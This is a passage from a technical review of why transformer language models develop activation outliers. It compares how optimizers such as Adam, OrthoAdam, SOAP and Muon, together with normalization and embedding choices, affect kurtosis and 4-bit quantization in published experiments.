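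These axes rotate with the stream. If the rows of the weight matrix correspond to stream coordinates and we rotate the stream by O, then G becomes OG, L becomes OLOᵀ, and the eigenvectors become OQ_L. The rotated gradient is then Q_LᵀOᵀOGQ_R, which is G′ again. Adam therefore computes the same S, and the final step is O times the old one. The order and sign of the eigenvectors are arbitrary, but this doesn't change the final step, because reordering or flipping the sign of Adam's input coordinates does the same to its update.

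The table shows the difference for the earlier example gradient (3, 1). It gives each optimizer's first step, without the learning rate and the minus sign. OrthoAdam's Q is a rotation by 30 degrees, and SOAP computes its eigenvectors from this one gradient.

| Optimizer | Step in the original coordinates | Step after rotating the problem by 45°, rotated back |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
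| OrthoAdam | (1.37, 0.37) | (0.71, 1.22) |
| SOAP | (0.95, 0.32) | (0.95, 0.32) |

OrthoAdam's step depends on the choice of coordinates as much as Adam's does. SOAP's step is the same whichever coordinates are used, and it points along the gradient.

Shampoo is a close relative of SOAP. In the rotated coordinates, the row sums of the squared gradient entries are the eigenvalues λᵢ of L, and the column sums are the eigenvalues μⱼ of R. AdaFactor stores only these sums and estimates the second moment of entry (i, j) as λᵢμⱼ/T, where T is the total. Dividing by its square root gives

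$$\sqrt{T}\;\frac{G'_{ij}}{\sqrt{\lambda_i}\sqrt{\mu_j}}$$

Rotating this back gives √T · L^(−1/2) G R^(−1/2). Apart from the overall scale, this is the update of a common Shampoo variant that uses the exponent −1/2 instead of −1/4. He and colleagues explain that Shampoo is therefore AdaFactor in a learned rotation. They used a rotated AdaFactor of this kind in their experiments, not a standard Shampoo implementation.

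### OrthoAdam's main results

Kaul and colleagues trained GPT-2 models of four sizes and one model with the Llama2 design. In the largest, with 1.4 billion parameters, they ran Adam in rotated coordinates and also replaced the standard softmax with softmax-1, which lets attention heads give almost no weight to any token. With both changes, kurtosis fell from 1656.5 to 3.1 on the first token and from 351.9 to 3.0 on all later tokens. Perplexity was 13.44 without the changes and 13.33 with them. At the two largest sizes, they trained only models with both changes or neither, so these figures don't show the effect of the optimizer alone.

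The smaller models do separate the two. All of them have no biases and a single learned scale in their normalization.

| Model | Tokens | Adam, standard softmax | OrthoAdam, standard softmax | OrthoAdam, softmax-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 60 million parameters | first | 313.8 | 260.8 | 7.6 |
| | later | 77.9 | 10.6 | 7.0 |
| GPT-2, 130 million | first | 514.9 | 446.4 | 10.1 |
| | later | 141.5 | 20.2 | 7.3 |
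| Llama2 design, 130 million | first | 435.0 | 435.8 | 4.2 |
| | later | 170.0 | 169.5 | 6.9 |

In the GPT-2 models, OrthoAdam alone removed most of the excess on later tokens but little of it on the first token. Softmax-1 alone showed the opposite pattern, as the previous section described. These results support the view that outlier dimensions and massive activations have different causes.

The Llama2 design doesn't fit this division. Neither change alone reduced its kurtosis on later tokens, but the two together brought it down to 6.9. Under the standard softmax, the models trained with Adam and OrthoAdam differ in kurtosis by less than 0.3%, and their largest activations on later tokens are 1627.4 and 1629.1. Two runs with different optimizers would normally differ by more than that, so the rotation may not have had any effect in this run.

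Even with both changes, the models with 60 and 130 million parameters have a kurtosis above the predicted 3. At width 768, a kurtosis of 7.3 is over 20 standard deviations above that prediction. The same 130-million-parameter design had a kurtosis of 3.0 after 40,000 steps, so some alignment seems to have built up between steps 40,000 and 320,000. In both models, the first token's kurtosis rises slightly in the final layers, and Kaul and colleagues leave the cause to future work.

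Low kurtosis also doesn't mean that the large values are gone. In the model with 350 million parameters, OrthoAdam and softmax-1 reduced the largest activation on later tokens from 3801.1 to 333.3, with a kurtosis of 3.1. If the 1024 entries look Gaussian, the largest is about 3.4 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is about 98 and the whole vector has a length of about 3,100. That is close to the 3801.1 that Adam put on a single coordinate. At 1.4 billion parameters, the same estimate gives a length of about 1,700, well below Adam's 7051.2. These are rough upper estimates, because they combine a maximum over many tokens with an average kurtosis. Even so, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from spreading large values over all coordinates instead of preventing them.

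Spreading the values is enough for quantization. Kaul and colleagues converted the weights and activations to 8-bit integers with one scale per tensor, the simplest and harshest scheme. The perplexity of the 1.4-billion-parameter model rose from 13.44 to 45.05 with Adam and the standard softmax, but only from 13.33 to 13.45 with both changes. With 4-bit weights, perplexity was 3577.7 without the changes and 13.6 with them. The Llama2 design's perplexity still rose by 3.54 points in 8 bits with both changes, compared with 26.22 without them. These tests also compare only both changes with neither, so they can't show how much of the benefit is due to OrthoAdam.

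### OrthoAdam's results depend on the architecture

In the ablation study, Kaul and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters for 40,000 steps and changed one part of the design at a time. None of the models in the table below has biases. The study did not include an Adam model with the standard softmax and a shared scale.

| Softmax | Normalization | Kurtosis, Adam | Kurtosis, OrthoAdam | Largest activation, OrthoAdam |
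|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax-1 | RMSNorm, one shared scale | 140.0 | 3.0 | 43.5 |
| Softmax-1 | RMSNorm, one gain per coordinate | 230.4 | 380.9 | 737.2 |
| Softmax-1 | LayerNorm | 244.7 | 188.4 | 514.6 |
| Standard | RMSNorm, one shared scale | – | 323.0 | 726.4 |

OrthoAdam removed the outliers in only one of these four designs. With one gain per coordinate, kurtosis was higher than with Adam. Kaul and colleagues acknowledge in their ablation discussion that the outliers return with LayerNorm or per-coordinate gains, but their abstract presents OrthoAdam as the remedy without mentioning this. Most current language models use the standard softmax and per-coordinate gains, both of which brought high kurtosis back.

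The two results with per-coordinate gains are compatible with the theory, because the prediction of 3 assumes a single shared scale. The theory doesn't predict how large the effect should be, and each figure comes from a single run, so the difference between 380.9 and 188.4 may not mean much.

The result for the standard softmax is harder to explain. The softmax acts on attention scores, which stay the same when we rotate the stream. Changing the softmax can make large values more useful to the model but can't favor a coordinate axis, so by the argument above, kurtosis should have been about 3 with either softmax. Anthropic's independent-rotations model, which should be nearly equivalent, did have a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, apparently with the ordinary softmax.

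One possible explanation is how the rotation acts on a weight matrix. The published algorithm treats each parameter tensor as a vector with n entries and multiplies it by an n × n matrix Q. For a 768 × 768 weight matrix, n is 589,824, and Q would have about 3.5 × 10¹¹ entries, which would take more than a terabyte in 32-bit precision. In practice Q must be smaller, perhaps a 768 × 768 matrix applied to one side of the gradient. Kaul and colleagues don't give its size. One side of a weight matrix corresponds to the stream and the other to the layer's hidden units. If Q mixed only the hidden units of some matrices, Adam would still scale each stream coordinate separately in those matrices, and the layers would again share preferred axes.

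Rounding is another possible explanation. With the standard softmax, the fully trained model with 130 million parameters had a first-token activation of 4285.0 under OrthoAdam. In the common 16-bit format, representable numbers of that size are 4 apart, so a model might well do better by keeping such a value in its own coordinate. The floating-point hypothesis would then apply after all, but only to massive activations. Nobody has tested either explanation, but repeating the run in 32-bit arithmetic, with Q on the stream side of every matrix, would test both.

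The size of the effect is also uncertain. The same design trained for 320,000 steps had a kurtosis of 20.2 on later tokens, far below the 323.0 in the ablation. If the ablation figure is an average over all 256 positions, the first token can add at most 768/256 = 3 to it, and the ordinary tokens must account for the rest. The two figures would agree if the average gave the first token far more weight, but then softmax-1 should have lowered the kurtosis of the Adam models by much more than the 7% seen under LayerNorm. Training the same design from several random seeds would show whether kurtosis varies this much between runs.

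### SOAP and rotated AdaFactor

He et al. compared AdamW and AdaFactor with their rotated versions in pre-norm models with 130 million parameters, trained on program code. The models used Simple RMSNorm, which has no trainable parameters and therefore meets the condition for equivariance. Both rotated optimizers greatly reduced kurtosis and trained faster per step. The learning rate stayed high for most of the run, which tends to increase outliers with Adam, so this was a demanding test. Further runs on 1 billion tokens gave the same result at different batch sizes, and therefore different numbers of steps, so rotation seems to matter more than the length of training.

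The rotated AdaFactor left the vocabulary side of the embedding table, which has an entry for each of the 50,000 tokens, unrotated. Rotating that side would require a 50,000 × 50,000 matrix, and it is unnecessary because only the other side has residual stream coordinates.

The OPT-125m models are a harder test because they use LayerNorm with per-coordinate gains, and exact figures are available for them. All runs in the table used a peak learning rate of 0.001, ε = 10⁻⁸ and no dropout. The three blocks are the same as before, including He and colleagues' Outlier Protected block, which lacks the usual normalization layers.

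| Block | RMS kurtosis, AdamW | RMS kurtosis, SOAP | Perplexity, AdamW | Perplexity, SOAP | In 8 bits, AdamW | In 8 bits, SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.4 | 5.1 | 15.40 | 14.80 | 59.0 | 16.43 |
| Gated attention | 28.8 | 16.7 | 14.99 | 14.65 | 17.04 | 15.64 |
| Outlier Protected | 12.0 | 1.2 | 14.96 | 14.71 | 15.60 | 14.87 |

In the standard block, SOAP cut kurtosis by 92% and produced the only usable 8-bit model. This block has the standard softmax and per-coordinate gains, the two features that brought back high kurtosis with OrthoAdam. A massive activation on a single token would also have raised RMS kurtosis sharply. OrthoAdam's failures are therefore not a general weakness of running Adam in rotated coordinates.

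The effect was weaker with gated attention, where kurtosis fell by only 42%, to 16.7. Keeping AdamW and raising ε to 10⁻⁵ did about as well in this block. He et al. don't explain the weaker effect. LayerNorm's gains can't be the whole reason, since the standard block has them too. Without repeated training runs, it's unclear whether the gap between the standard block's 5.1 and the gated block's 16.7 is reliable. If all directions were equally likely, RMS kurtosis would be at most about 3, so SOAP left some alignment with the axes in the standard block as well.

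SOAP and AdamW also differed in the decay rate β₁. He and colleagues kept SOAP's default of 0.95, while the OPT setup uses 0.9 for AdamW. This small difference is unlikely to explain a twelvefold drop in kurtosis, but it may contribute to the differences in perplexity.

The abstract of their paper reports that both approaches, the new block and the optimizers with learned rotations, reduce outliers in models of up to 7 billion parameters. However, they trained the 1.2 and 7 billion parameter models only with AdamW, and they suggest testing second-order optimizers at scale in future work. The evidence for SOAP therefore covers only models of up to about 130 million parameters. Tokens in models trained with the rotated optimizers are also strongly similar to each other, which shows that large shared components can remain even when they don't lie along single coordinates.

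### Does the rotation slow training down?

According to Kaul and colleagues, OrthoAdam has no performance penalty, and SOAP improved perplexity. But Maes and colleagues found that randomly rotating all parameters slowed GPT-2 training by 16%. Milligan (2025) writes in *What Does the Adam Optimizer Actually Adapt To?* that the choice of basis can both improve and destroy Adam's performance. His thesis isn't independent evidence, because its chapter on rotations is the Maes study, which he co-authored.

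*S2D* cites earlier work as showing that outliers disappear without performance loss when the training basis is rotated, and concludes that models don't need them. The results above support only the narrower claim that models don't need the large values to be aligned with the axes. The vectors may still be large in other directions, and the model may need them to be.

Part of the conflict arises because Maes and colleagues compared training speed, while Kaul and colleagues compared final perplexity. Kaul and colleagues' 130-million-parameter Adam model improved from a perplexity of 26.6 after 40,000 steps to 22.7 after 320,000. Its loss fell by 0.16 nats over three doublings of training steps, or 0.053 per doubling. A model that trains 16% more slowly is behind by about a fifth of a doubling, or 0.011 nats, which would raise its perplexity from 22.7 to only about 23.0.

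OrthoAdam's perplexities show differences of this size. Kaul and colleagues trained nine pairs of models that differ only in the optimizer, six in the main experiments and three in the ablations. OrthoAdam's perplexity was 0.1 to 0.5 higher in eight pairs and equal in the ninth. The differences are small and each comes from a single pair of runs, but nearly all of them favor Adam. Softmax-1 lowered the perplexity of matched Adam models by 0.2 to 0.4, so comparing models that have both changes with models that have neither hides the increase from the rotation. A small slowdown is therefore compatible with both studies.

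The studies also rotated different things.

| Study | What each rotation mixes | Source of the rotation | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maes and colleagues, global | all parameters of the model | random | 16% slower for GPT-2, 96% for a vision transformer |
| Maes and colleagues, layer-wise | the weights of one layer | random | slower, but less so than global |
| Maes and colleagues, output-wise | the weights into one output unit | random | none, or slightly faster for GPT-2 |
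| Maes and colleagues, singular vectors | the rows and columns of one matrix | the gradient | faster |
| Kaul and colleagues, OrthoAdam | one parameter tensor, or one side of it | random | perplexity 0 to 0.5 higher |
| He and colleagues, SOAP | the rows and columns of one matrix | the gradients | perplexity 0.25 to 0.6 lower |

The global rotation is the most drastic. A GPT-2 model has about 125 million parameters, so a full rotation matrix would need more than 10¹⁶ entries, and researchers have to approximate it. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* does this by shuffling the parameters, arranging them in a three-dimensional block and rotating along each of its three sides. If the sides are equal, this takes three matrices of only about 500 × 500. Two rounds mix weights from every part of the model, which makes Adam converge more slowly. Maes and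 colleagues combined shuffling with many small rotations. In their experiments, SGD trained the same with and without the rotations, so rounding errors do not explain Adam's slowdown.

A random rotation of the residual stream mixes far fewer weights together than a layer-wise rotation does. In a reading matrix, it mixes the weights that lead into one hidden unit, which is an output-wise rotation. In a writing matrix, it mixes the weights that lead out of one hidden unit, which Maes and colleagues call an input-wise rotation and found to be somewhat harmful. They did not test the two combined in this way. Their results suggest that the combination should do at most as much harm as a layer-wise rotation, and possibly none, which fits OrthoAdam's slightly worse perplexity.

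Token frequency may explain why the wider rotations do more harm. Milligan reports that gradient descent fails on language data because some tokens are far more common than others, while Adam is unaffected. Adam can scale its updates to each token's weights in the embedding and unembedding matrices to suit how often the token occurs. A global or layer-wise rotation mixes the weights of common and rare tokens, so Adam can no longer scale them separately. Rotating only the stream side of the matrices keeps each token's weights apart. If this is the reason, removing the stream's preferred axes should do little harm, because the scales that matter most to Adam are on the token side.

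The singular-vector rotation, which is taken from the gradients, sped up training, in line with SOAP's lower perplexity. To find out why, Maes and colleagues resumed training for 500 steps and measured how evenly the updates spread over different directions, using the variation among each update's singular values. The updates were most even with the singular-vector rotation and least even with the global one, which matches the order of training speed. Another candidate explanation, based on an upper bound on the size of single gradient entries, wrongly predicted that the global rotation would help. Maes and colleagues don't prove that more even updates cause faster training.

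They also measured only the loss, not the outliers. Their output-wise rotation would be a useful test of the cause because it keeps Adam's scale for each stream coordinate in the matrices that write to the stream and removes it from those that read from it, without slowing training. Measuring kurtosis in the resulting model would show which kind of matrix the outliers depend on.

SOAP trains faster per step but doesn't save computing resources overall, because it has to store L, R and their eigenvectors for every weight matrix and regularly recompute the eigenvectors, every 10 steps in He and colleagues' runs. For a feed-forward matrix with 768 × 3072 weights, one of these extra matrices has 9.4 million entries, four times as many as the weight matrix. OrthoAdam avoids the eigenvectors but still needs two extra matrix multiplications per tensor and step, and Kaul and colleagues don't report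 how much time these take. Both optimizers leave the network's architecture unchanged, so they add no computation when the model is in use, unlike methods that rotate a trained model before quantizing it.

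## Does training with Muon remove the outliers?

SOAP lowered kurtosis, but it takes a lot of computation, and He and colleagues tested it only on models of about 130 million parameters. Muon's update also rotates with the coordinates of the residual stream, and it takes little more computation than Adam, so developers can use it on much larger models. If Adam's separate scaling of each parameter were the whole cause of the outliers, switching to Muon should remove them. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the switch alone lowered excess kurtosis only from 1818.56 to 1575.12. Also changing the normalization layers and the embeddings brought it to 0.04.

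### How developers use Muon

Before each step, Muon sets all singular values of a weight matrix's momentum to 1. Singular values of 10, 1 and 0.01 all become 1, so the weights move as far in directions with tiny gradients as in directions with large ones. *Survey of Optimizers* (Xu, 2026) describes the result as the step that lowers the loss fastest, to first order, among steps whose largest singular value is within a fixed limit.

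Computing singular values at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates the result with a few matrix multiplications. The simplest version, the Newton–Schulz iteration, first scales the matrix down and then repeats

$$X \leftarrow \tfrac{3}{2}X - \tfrac{1}{2}XX^\top X$$

This changes each singular value s to 1.5s − 0.5s³ and leaves the singular vectors unchanged. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 1.00 in four steps, but a value of 0.01 reaches only about 0.08 after five steps. Muon therefore uses different coefficients that raise small values faster, but the values end near 1 instead of exactly at 1.

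Muon and Adam also take steps of different sizes at the same learning rate. The squared entries of Muon's update to a 2048 × 2048 matrix add up to 2048, so a typical entry is about 1/√2048 ≈ 0.02, compared with about 1 for Adam. Implementations often correct for the shape of the matrix.

Models "trained with Muon" rarely use it for every parameter. According to Xu, practical setups leave many parameters outside the hidden matrices to AdamW. Normalization gains are vectors, so they have no singular values to equalize, and the rows of an embedding matrix belong to tokens that occur at very different rates. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, found that applying Muon to the embeddings slowed training by a further 6%. They also note that Muon's developers got better convergence with Adam on those matrices.

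This exception matters for the outliers because the embedding matrix writes directly to the residual stream, and Adam scales the matrix's updates separately for each stream coordinate.

### Outlier-Safe Pre-Training

Park and colleagues wanted a recipe that prevents outliers from the start, works at the scale of commercial training and leaves a model that standard software can run. They call it Outlier-Safe Pre-Training. It uses Muon for the hidden matrices and Adam for the embeddings, and changes the network in two ways:

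- **Single-scale normalization.** Each normalization layer has one learned scale for the whole vector, as in Anthropic's test. Park and colleagues first tried versions with a fixed scale. A small scale slowed early training, and a scale of 1 made training unstable later, so they let the model learn it.
- **Embedding projection.** A learned d × d matrix follows the embedding and another precedes the unembedding. Both start as orthogonal matrices, which keeps the embedding vectors at their original length. After training, one can multiply them into the embedding matrices, so the finished model has no extra parts.

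Muon was chosen over other equivariant optimizers for practical reasons. On 512 of Google's TPU chips, training ran at 4.07 million tokens per second with Adam, 3.99 million with Muon and 3.07 million with Shampoo. Muon needs a third less memory than Adam because it stores one running average per weight instead of two. Shampoo needs about three times as much memory as Adam. With SOAP, the training program took at least three hours just to compile.

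The models follow the design of Llama, Meta's family of open language models. Park and colleagues used batches of 4 million tokens, so the shorter runs, on 100 billion tokens, lasted about 25,000 steps. The peak learning rate was 0.005 for Adam and 0.0005 for Muon. The accompanying code repository, dmis-lab's *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training* (2025), lists the remaining Muon settings: a momentum decay of 0.95 and five steps of the iteration.

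### The ablation on 100 billion tokens

The table shows all six designs. The last column gives perplexity after simple rounding of the weights, the activations and the stored keys and values to 4 bits.

| Hidden matrices | Embeddings | Normalization | Embedding projection | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity | Perplexity in 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Adam | one gain per coordinate | no | 1818.56 | 11.4 | 80,000 |
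| Muon | Adam | one gain per coordinate | no | 1575.12 | 11.4 | 10,000 |
| Muon | Muon | one gain per coordinate | no | 361.35 | 11.7 | 800,000 |
| Muon | Adam | one gain per coordinate | yes | 703.23 | 12.3 | 114.6 |
| Muon | Adam | one shared scale | no | 66.69 | 11.2 | 44.2 |
| Muon | Adam | one shared scale | yes | 0.04 | 11.2 | 19.6 |

Replacing Adam with Muon in the hidden matrices lowered excess kurtosis by only 13%. Using Muon for the embeddings as well removed 77% of what was left, although the embeddings are a small part of the model. Single-scale normalization had the largest effect of any single change, lowering kurtosis by 96% from the second row. The projection by itself cut kurtosis by 55% but made the model slightly worse, with a perplexity of 12.3 against 11.4.

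Park and colleagues write that Muon "eliminates privileged bases inherent to diagonal preconditioning", which is accurate of the update rule. They add that this prevents outliers, but their second row contradicts that. Elsewhere in the paper, they say more carefully that switching to Muon alone is insufficient. Their plots of the inputs to the 20th feed-forward block support this, with a scale that runs to about 4 with Muon alone, 2 with Adam and 0.5 with the full recipe.

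The third row is the hardest to reconcile with the view that Adam is the only cause. Muon trained every weight matrix in this model, including the embeddings, and excess kurtosis was still 361.35. Per-coordinate gains were the only remaining part of the design that treats the axes differently from other directions. Kaul and colleagues saw something similar with OrthoAdam, where kurtosis rose from near 3 to several hundred when they restored these gains.

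The table lacks two informative runs. The first is Adam with both architectural changes. Without it, the table can't show that the full recipe needs Muon. The recipe probably does need it, because Adam would still scale each stream coordinate separately in all the hidden matrices, and both Anthropic and Kaul and colleagues found high kurtosis in Adam-trained models with a single shared scale. The second is Muon on all matrices, including embeddings, with the shared scale and no projection. By the equivariance argument, its excess kurtosis should also be close to 0, and this run would show whether the projection does anything beyond shielding the stream from Adam.

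The table gives one kurtosis value per design, with no error range, so it doesn't show how much kurtosis varies between random seeds. Adam's peak learning rate was also five times the one Kaul and colleagues used. Higher rates tend to raise kurtosis, so Adam might have ended below 1818.56 with a lower rate.

Park and colleagues also don't specify whether the "activation X" in their definition of kurtosis is the vector of one token or all the activations in a batch. In the earlier example of 1000 tokens at width 1280, with a single entry of 2000, the kurtosis averages about 4.3 when computed per token but is about 730,000 when computed over all 1.28 million values. Values within the table can be compared as long as the method is the same throughout, but 1818.56 can't safely be compared with the 140 that Kaul and colleagues report for Adam.

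### Why an equivariant optimizer can leave outliers

The prediction that token kurtosis stays near 3 depends on the starting weights and exact arithmetic. It also requires the optimizer to be equivariant for *every* parameter and the rotated network to belong to the same family as the original. Each of the first five designs breaks at least one of these last two conditions.

Per-coordinate gains break the second condition whichever optimizer trains the matrices. Take a stream of two coordinates with gains 2 and 1, and rotate it by 45 degrees. To compute the same function, the rotated network would need to replace the two gains with

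$$R\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}R^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0.5\\0.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The entries of 0.5 mix the two coordinates, which no pair of gains can do. The gains therefore make the network's own axes different from other directions, and training with Muon carries that difference into the weights.

Training the embeddings with Adam breaks the first condition. If Adam pushes the starting vectors towards certain axes, every later layer reads a stream with preferred coordinates, and Muon has no mechanism for removing them. For one token, the gradient exᵀ of a reading matrix has a single nonzero singular value. Muon sets this value to 1, which leaves the direction of the stream vector x unchanged. If x has one coordinate at 50 and 1279 drawn from a standard normal, its length is about 61, so in the unit vector the outlier coordinate is 0.81 and a typical other coordinate is 0.016.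 Muon's update therefore changes the weights on the outlier coordinate about 50 times as much as those on a typical other coordinate, the same ratio as in the gradient.

Park and colleagues write that outliers, once they form anywhere, spread through the whole network. Because Muon is equivariant, it doesn't create a preference for the axes, but it does preserve any preference that another part of the model introduces.

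The embedding projection repairs this, and the reason is stronger than the one its designers give. They describe it as spreading any outliers in the embeddings over many coordinates, by analogy with methods that rotate finished models before quantization. But the projection also makes the training of the embeddings independent of the stream's axes. Let e_t be the embedding of token t and P the projection, so that the stream starts at x₀ = P e_t, and let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to x₀. Then

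$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_t}=P^\top\delta,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial P}=\delta\,e_t^\top$$

If we rotate the stream by R, P becomes RP and δ becomes Rδ. The first gradient becomes PᵀRᵀRδ = Pᵀδ, which is unchanged, so Adam computes the same steps for the embeddings. Adam's preferred axes are still there, but in the space before the projection. The second gradient becomes Rδe_tᵀ, which rotates together with P, and so does Muon's update. The same calculation works for the projection before the unembedding.

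With the shared scale and a randomly drawn orthogonal P, the full recipe meets the conditions, so its excess kurtosis should be 0 apart from chance and rounding. At a width of about 2,000, chance alone produces differences of about 0.11 for a single token, so the measured 0.04 is consistent with 0. Each of the other five designs violates a condition and has clear outliers. This is arguably the best match between the equivariance argument and a language model of realistic size, but the argument predicts only which designs have no outliers, not how large the outliers are in the rest. For instance, it can't explain why the third row has half the kurtosis of the fourth, when both violate only the condition on gains.

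In the OrthoAdam experiments, high kurtosis returned with the standard softmax. The Outlier-Safe models use the Llama design with its softmax unchanged and still reached a kurtosis of 0.04, so the standard softmax doesn't force outliers onto the axes. That makes it more likely that something in OrthoAdam's implementation, or rounding, caused the high kurtosis in its experiments.

Xu describes a more general principle for mixing optimizers, which is that each parameter block's update should commute with any transformation that leaves the block's function unchanged. For an embedding matrix, this favors the version of Adam with one scale per token, which would be a less compute-intensive alternative to the projection.

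*NorMuon*, however, adds adaptive learning rates back on top of Muon's update, and it reports 11.31% better training efficiency than plain Muon for a 1.1-billion-parameter model. The adaptive rates could undermine the result if each output unit of a matrix has its own. Each coordinate of the stream would then have its own rate in the matrices that write to it, and the update would no longer be equivariant. The effect on kurtosis could be small, since the Muon step before the rescaling still treats all directions alike, but it would be easy to measure.

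### One trillion tokens

Park and colleagues then trained a model with the full recipe and an Adam baseline on 1 trillion tokens, ten times as many as in the ablation runs. Kurtosis stayed low throughout training in the model with the full recipe. Their abstract gives kurtosis values of 0.04 and 1818.56 shortly after describing this run, but both come from the ablation runs.

| Measure | Adam | Full recipe |
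|---|---|---|
| Average score on 10 benchmarks, no quantization | 45.9 | 44.4 |
| Average score, 4 bits | 26.5 | 35.7 |
| Perplexity, 4 bits, simple rounding | 14,475.51 | 45.92 |
| Perplexity, 4 bits, with a fixed rotation inside the feed-forward blocks | 4,794.00 | 19.27 |
| Perplexity, 4 bits, QuaRot | 16.62 | 14.38 |
| Perplexity, 4 bits, SpinQuant | 14.94 | 13.66 |

After quantization, the Adam model performs at about the level of guessing, as do most of the 12 openly available models of similar size that Park and colleagues tested in the same way. The outlier-free model keeps much of its ability. Without quantization, however, it scores 1.5 points lower than the Adam model on average. The largest gap is on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where it scores 10.5 and the Adam model scores 14.5.

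The methods in the last two rows rotate a finished model before quantizing it. QuaRot uses a fixed rotation, and SpinQuant learns one. Both bring the Adam model's perplexity from 14,475 to within 1.3 to 2.2 points of the outlier-free model's. Rotation doesn't shorten any vector or remove any strong direction, so most of the damage in the Adam model must have come from the alignment of large values with single coordinates, which is the part that a change of optimizer can affect.

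Park and colleagues also looked for massive activations, those more than 6 standard deviations from the mean. The Adam model had them, mainly on delimiters and similar tokens. The other model had none, but its attention heads still concentrated on the first tokens. Attention sinks can therefore occur without outliers, as they did in Guo and colleagues' small SGD-trained model.

The two models seem to produce their sinks differently. In the Adam model, the attention scores for most non-sink tokens were strongly negative, while in the outlier-free model the scores of sink and non-sink tokens were more balanced. A head can ignore most tokens without giving them very negative scores, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. For example, (0, −10, −10) and (10, 0, 0) give the same weights. In the heads with sinks, the outlier-free model spread the large query and key values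 over many channels instead of concentrating them in a few.

Neither kurtosis nor the threshold of 6 standard deviations would detect a first-token vector ten times longer than the others if it pointed in a random direction. dmis-lab has released the checkpoints of all six ablation models, so anyone can measure the length of each token's vector.

### Muon compared with five other optimizers

A second group judged Muon less favorably. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters using AdamW, Muon, Shampoo, SOAP, PSGD (which, like Shampoo, tries to account for the curvature of the loss) and Scion (a relative of Muon). The models follow the design of OLMo2, an open language model, with RMSNorm, normalized queries and keys, and no biases. The group tuned each optimizer's settings on the smallest model, then tried eight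 learning rates per optimizer at each size up to 760 million parameters.

Without quantization, Muon gave the highest benchmark accuracy at every size from 350 million parameters up. Of the six optimizers, Muon also had the lowest max-to-median ratio (MMR) and Shampoo the highest. Raising the learning rate raised the MMR with every optimizer. This extends what He and colleagues found for Adam, and it suggests that the learning rate affects the size of outliers through more than Adam's scaling. Since OLMo2's normalization usually has one gain per coordinate, the equivariance argument doesn't predict a low MMR for any of these models, including those trained with Muon.

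Shampoo's position is surprising because its update is equivariant in the same sense as Muon's, and rotated AdaFactor, its close relative, greatly reduced kurtosis in He and colleagues' experiments. The gains may again be the cause, but AdamW has the same gains, so they don't explain why Shampoo should do worse than AdamW. The implementation could matter, because many versions of Shampoo split large matrices into blocks of rows and columns and process each block separately. A rotation that mixes coordinates from different blocks would then change the result. Vlassis and colleagues also measured the MMR only at the input to the model's last linear layer, and the values there may not represent those in earlier layers.

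To compare the effects of quantization fairly, they took a checkpoint from each run at the same validation loss and rounded the weights and inputs of all linear layers to 4 bits, with a separate scale for each row. The table gives the average accuracy on three benchmarks after this rounding.

| Optimizer | 350 million parameters | 760 million | 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 49.23 | 59.22 | 62.51 |
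| Muon | 47.42 | 50.00 | 47.75 |
| PSGD | 50.09 | 52.11 | – |
| Scion | 49.80 | 53.74 | – |
| Shampoo | 53.93 | 59.26 | 63.88 |
| SOAP | 49.08 | 46.22 | – |

Shampoo had the highest MMR and lost the least accuracy after quantization, although its lead over AdamW was negligible at 760 million parameters. Muon had the lowest MMR and fell almost 15 points behind AdamW at 1.5 billion parameters. Among the models with 760 million parameters, neither MMR nor kurtosis clearly correlated with accuracy after quantization.

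The ablation by Park and colleagues contains a similar mismatch. The model trained with Muon on all matrices had less than a quarter of the kurtosis of the model that used Adam for the embeddings, but its 4-bit perplexity was 80 times as high. So in both papers, switching to Muon was not enough to make a model robust to 4-bit rounding. The papers differ on whether removing the outliers altogether would be enough, because Vlassis and colleagues did not train a model with the full recipe.

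Their explanation is that an outlier statistic describes the rounding error in one layer, while accuracy depends on how errors build up across all of them. Let h be the activations that enter a layer f, and let h^q and f^q be the quantized versions. The error in the layer's output is f^q(h^q) − f(h), and it splits exactly into two parts:

$$a=\tfrac12\big[f^q(h^q)-f^q(h)+f(h^q)-f(h)\big],\qquad b=\tfrac12\big[f^q(h^q)-f(h^q)+f^q(h)-f(h)\big]$$

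Part a is the error that the layer inherits from its input, and part b is the error that it adds by being rounded itself. Suppose f doubles its input, f^q multiplies it by 2.1, h is 1 and h^q is 1.1. The total error is 2.31 − 2 = 0.31, of which 0.205 is inherited and 0.105 is new. The squared error relative to the true output is then

$$R=\frac{\lVert a\rVert^2+\lVert b\rVert^2+2\langle a,b\rangle}{\lVert f(h)\rVert^2}$$

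or about 0.024 in the example. Vlassis and colleagues follow this quantity through the network and find that a metric based on it correlates strongly with the accuracy of the quantized models.

Inherited error could also explain why Muon's models degrade, though this is a conjecture. Rounding noise points in roughly random directions, and a weight matrix amplifies it by about the root mean square of its singular values. If a layer has one singular value of 10 and 99 of 1, random noise grows 1.4 times while a signal along the dominant direction grows 10 times, so the noise shrinks sevenfold relative to the signal. With 100 equal singular values, the noise doesn't shrink relative to the signal. Muon gives every direction of an update equal weight, and if the trained matrices end up with flatter singular values as a result, they would filter out less noise. A strong shared direction would then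 help robustness, provided it doesn't lie along a single axis.

### Models that Muon only fine-tuned

Two papers from 2026 don't provide further tests of Muon, although they may appear to. The first, *S2D*, shows large activation outliers after training with AdamW and with Muon, but it used Muon only to fine-tune SigLIP2, an image encoder that had already undergone long pre-training with AdamW. *S2D* notes that Muon's benefits are meant for training from scratch and are small in this case.

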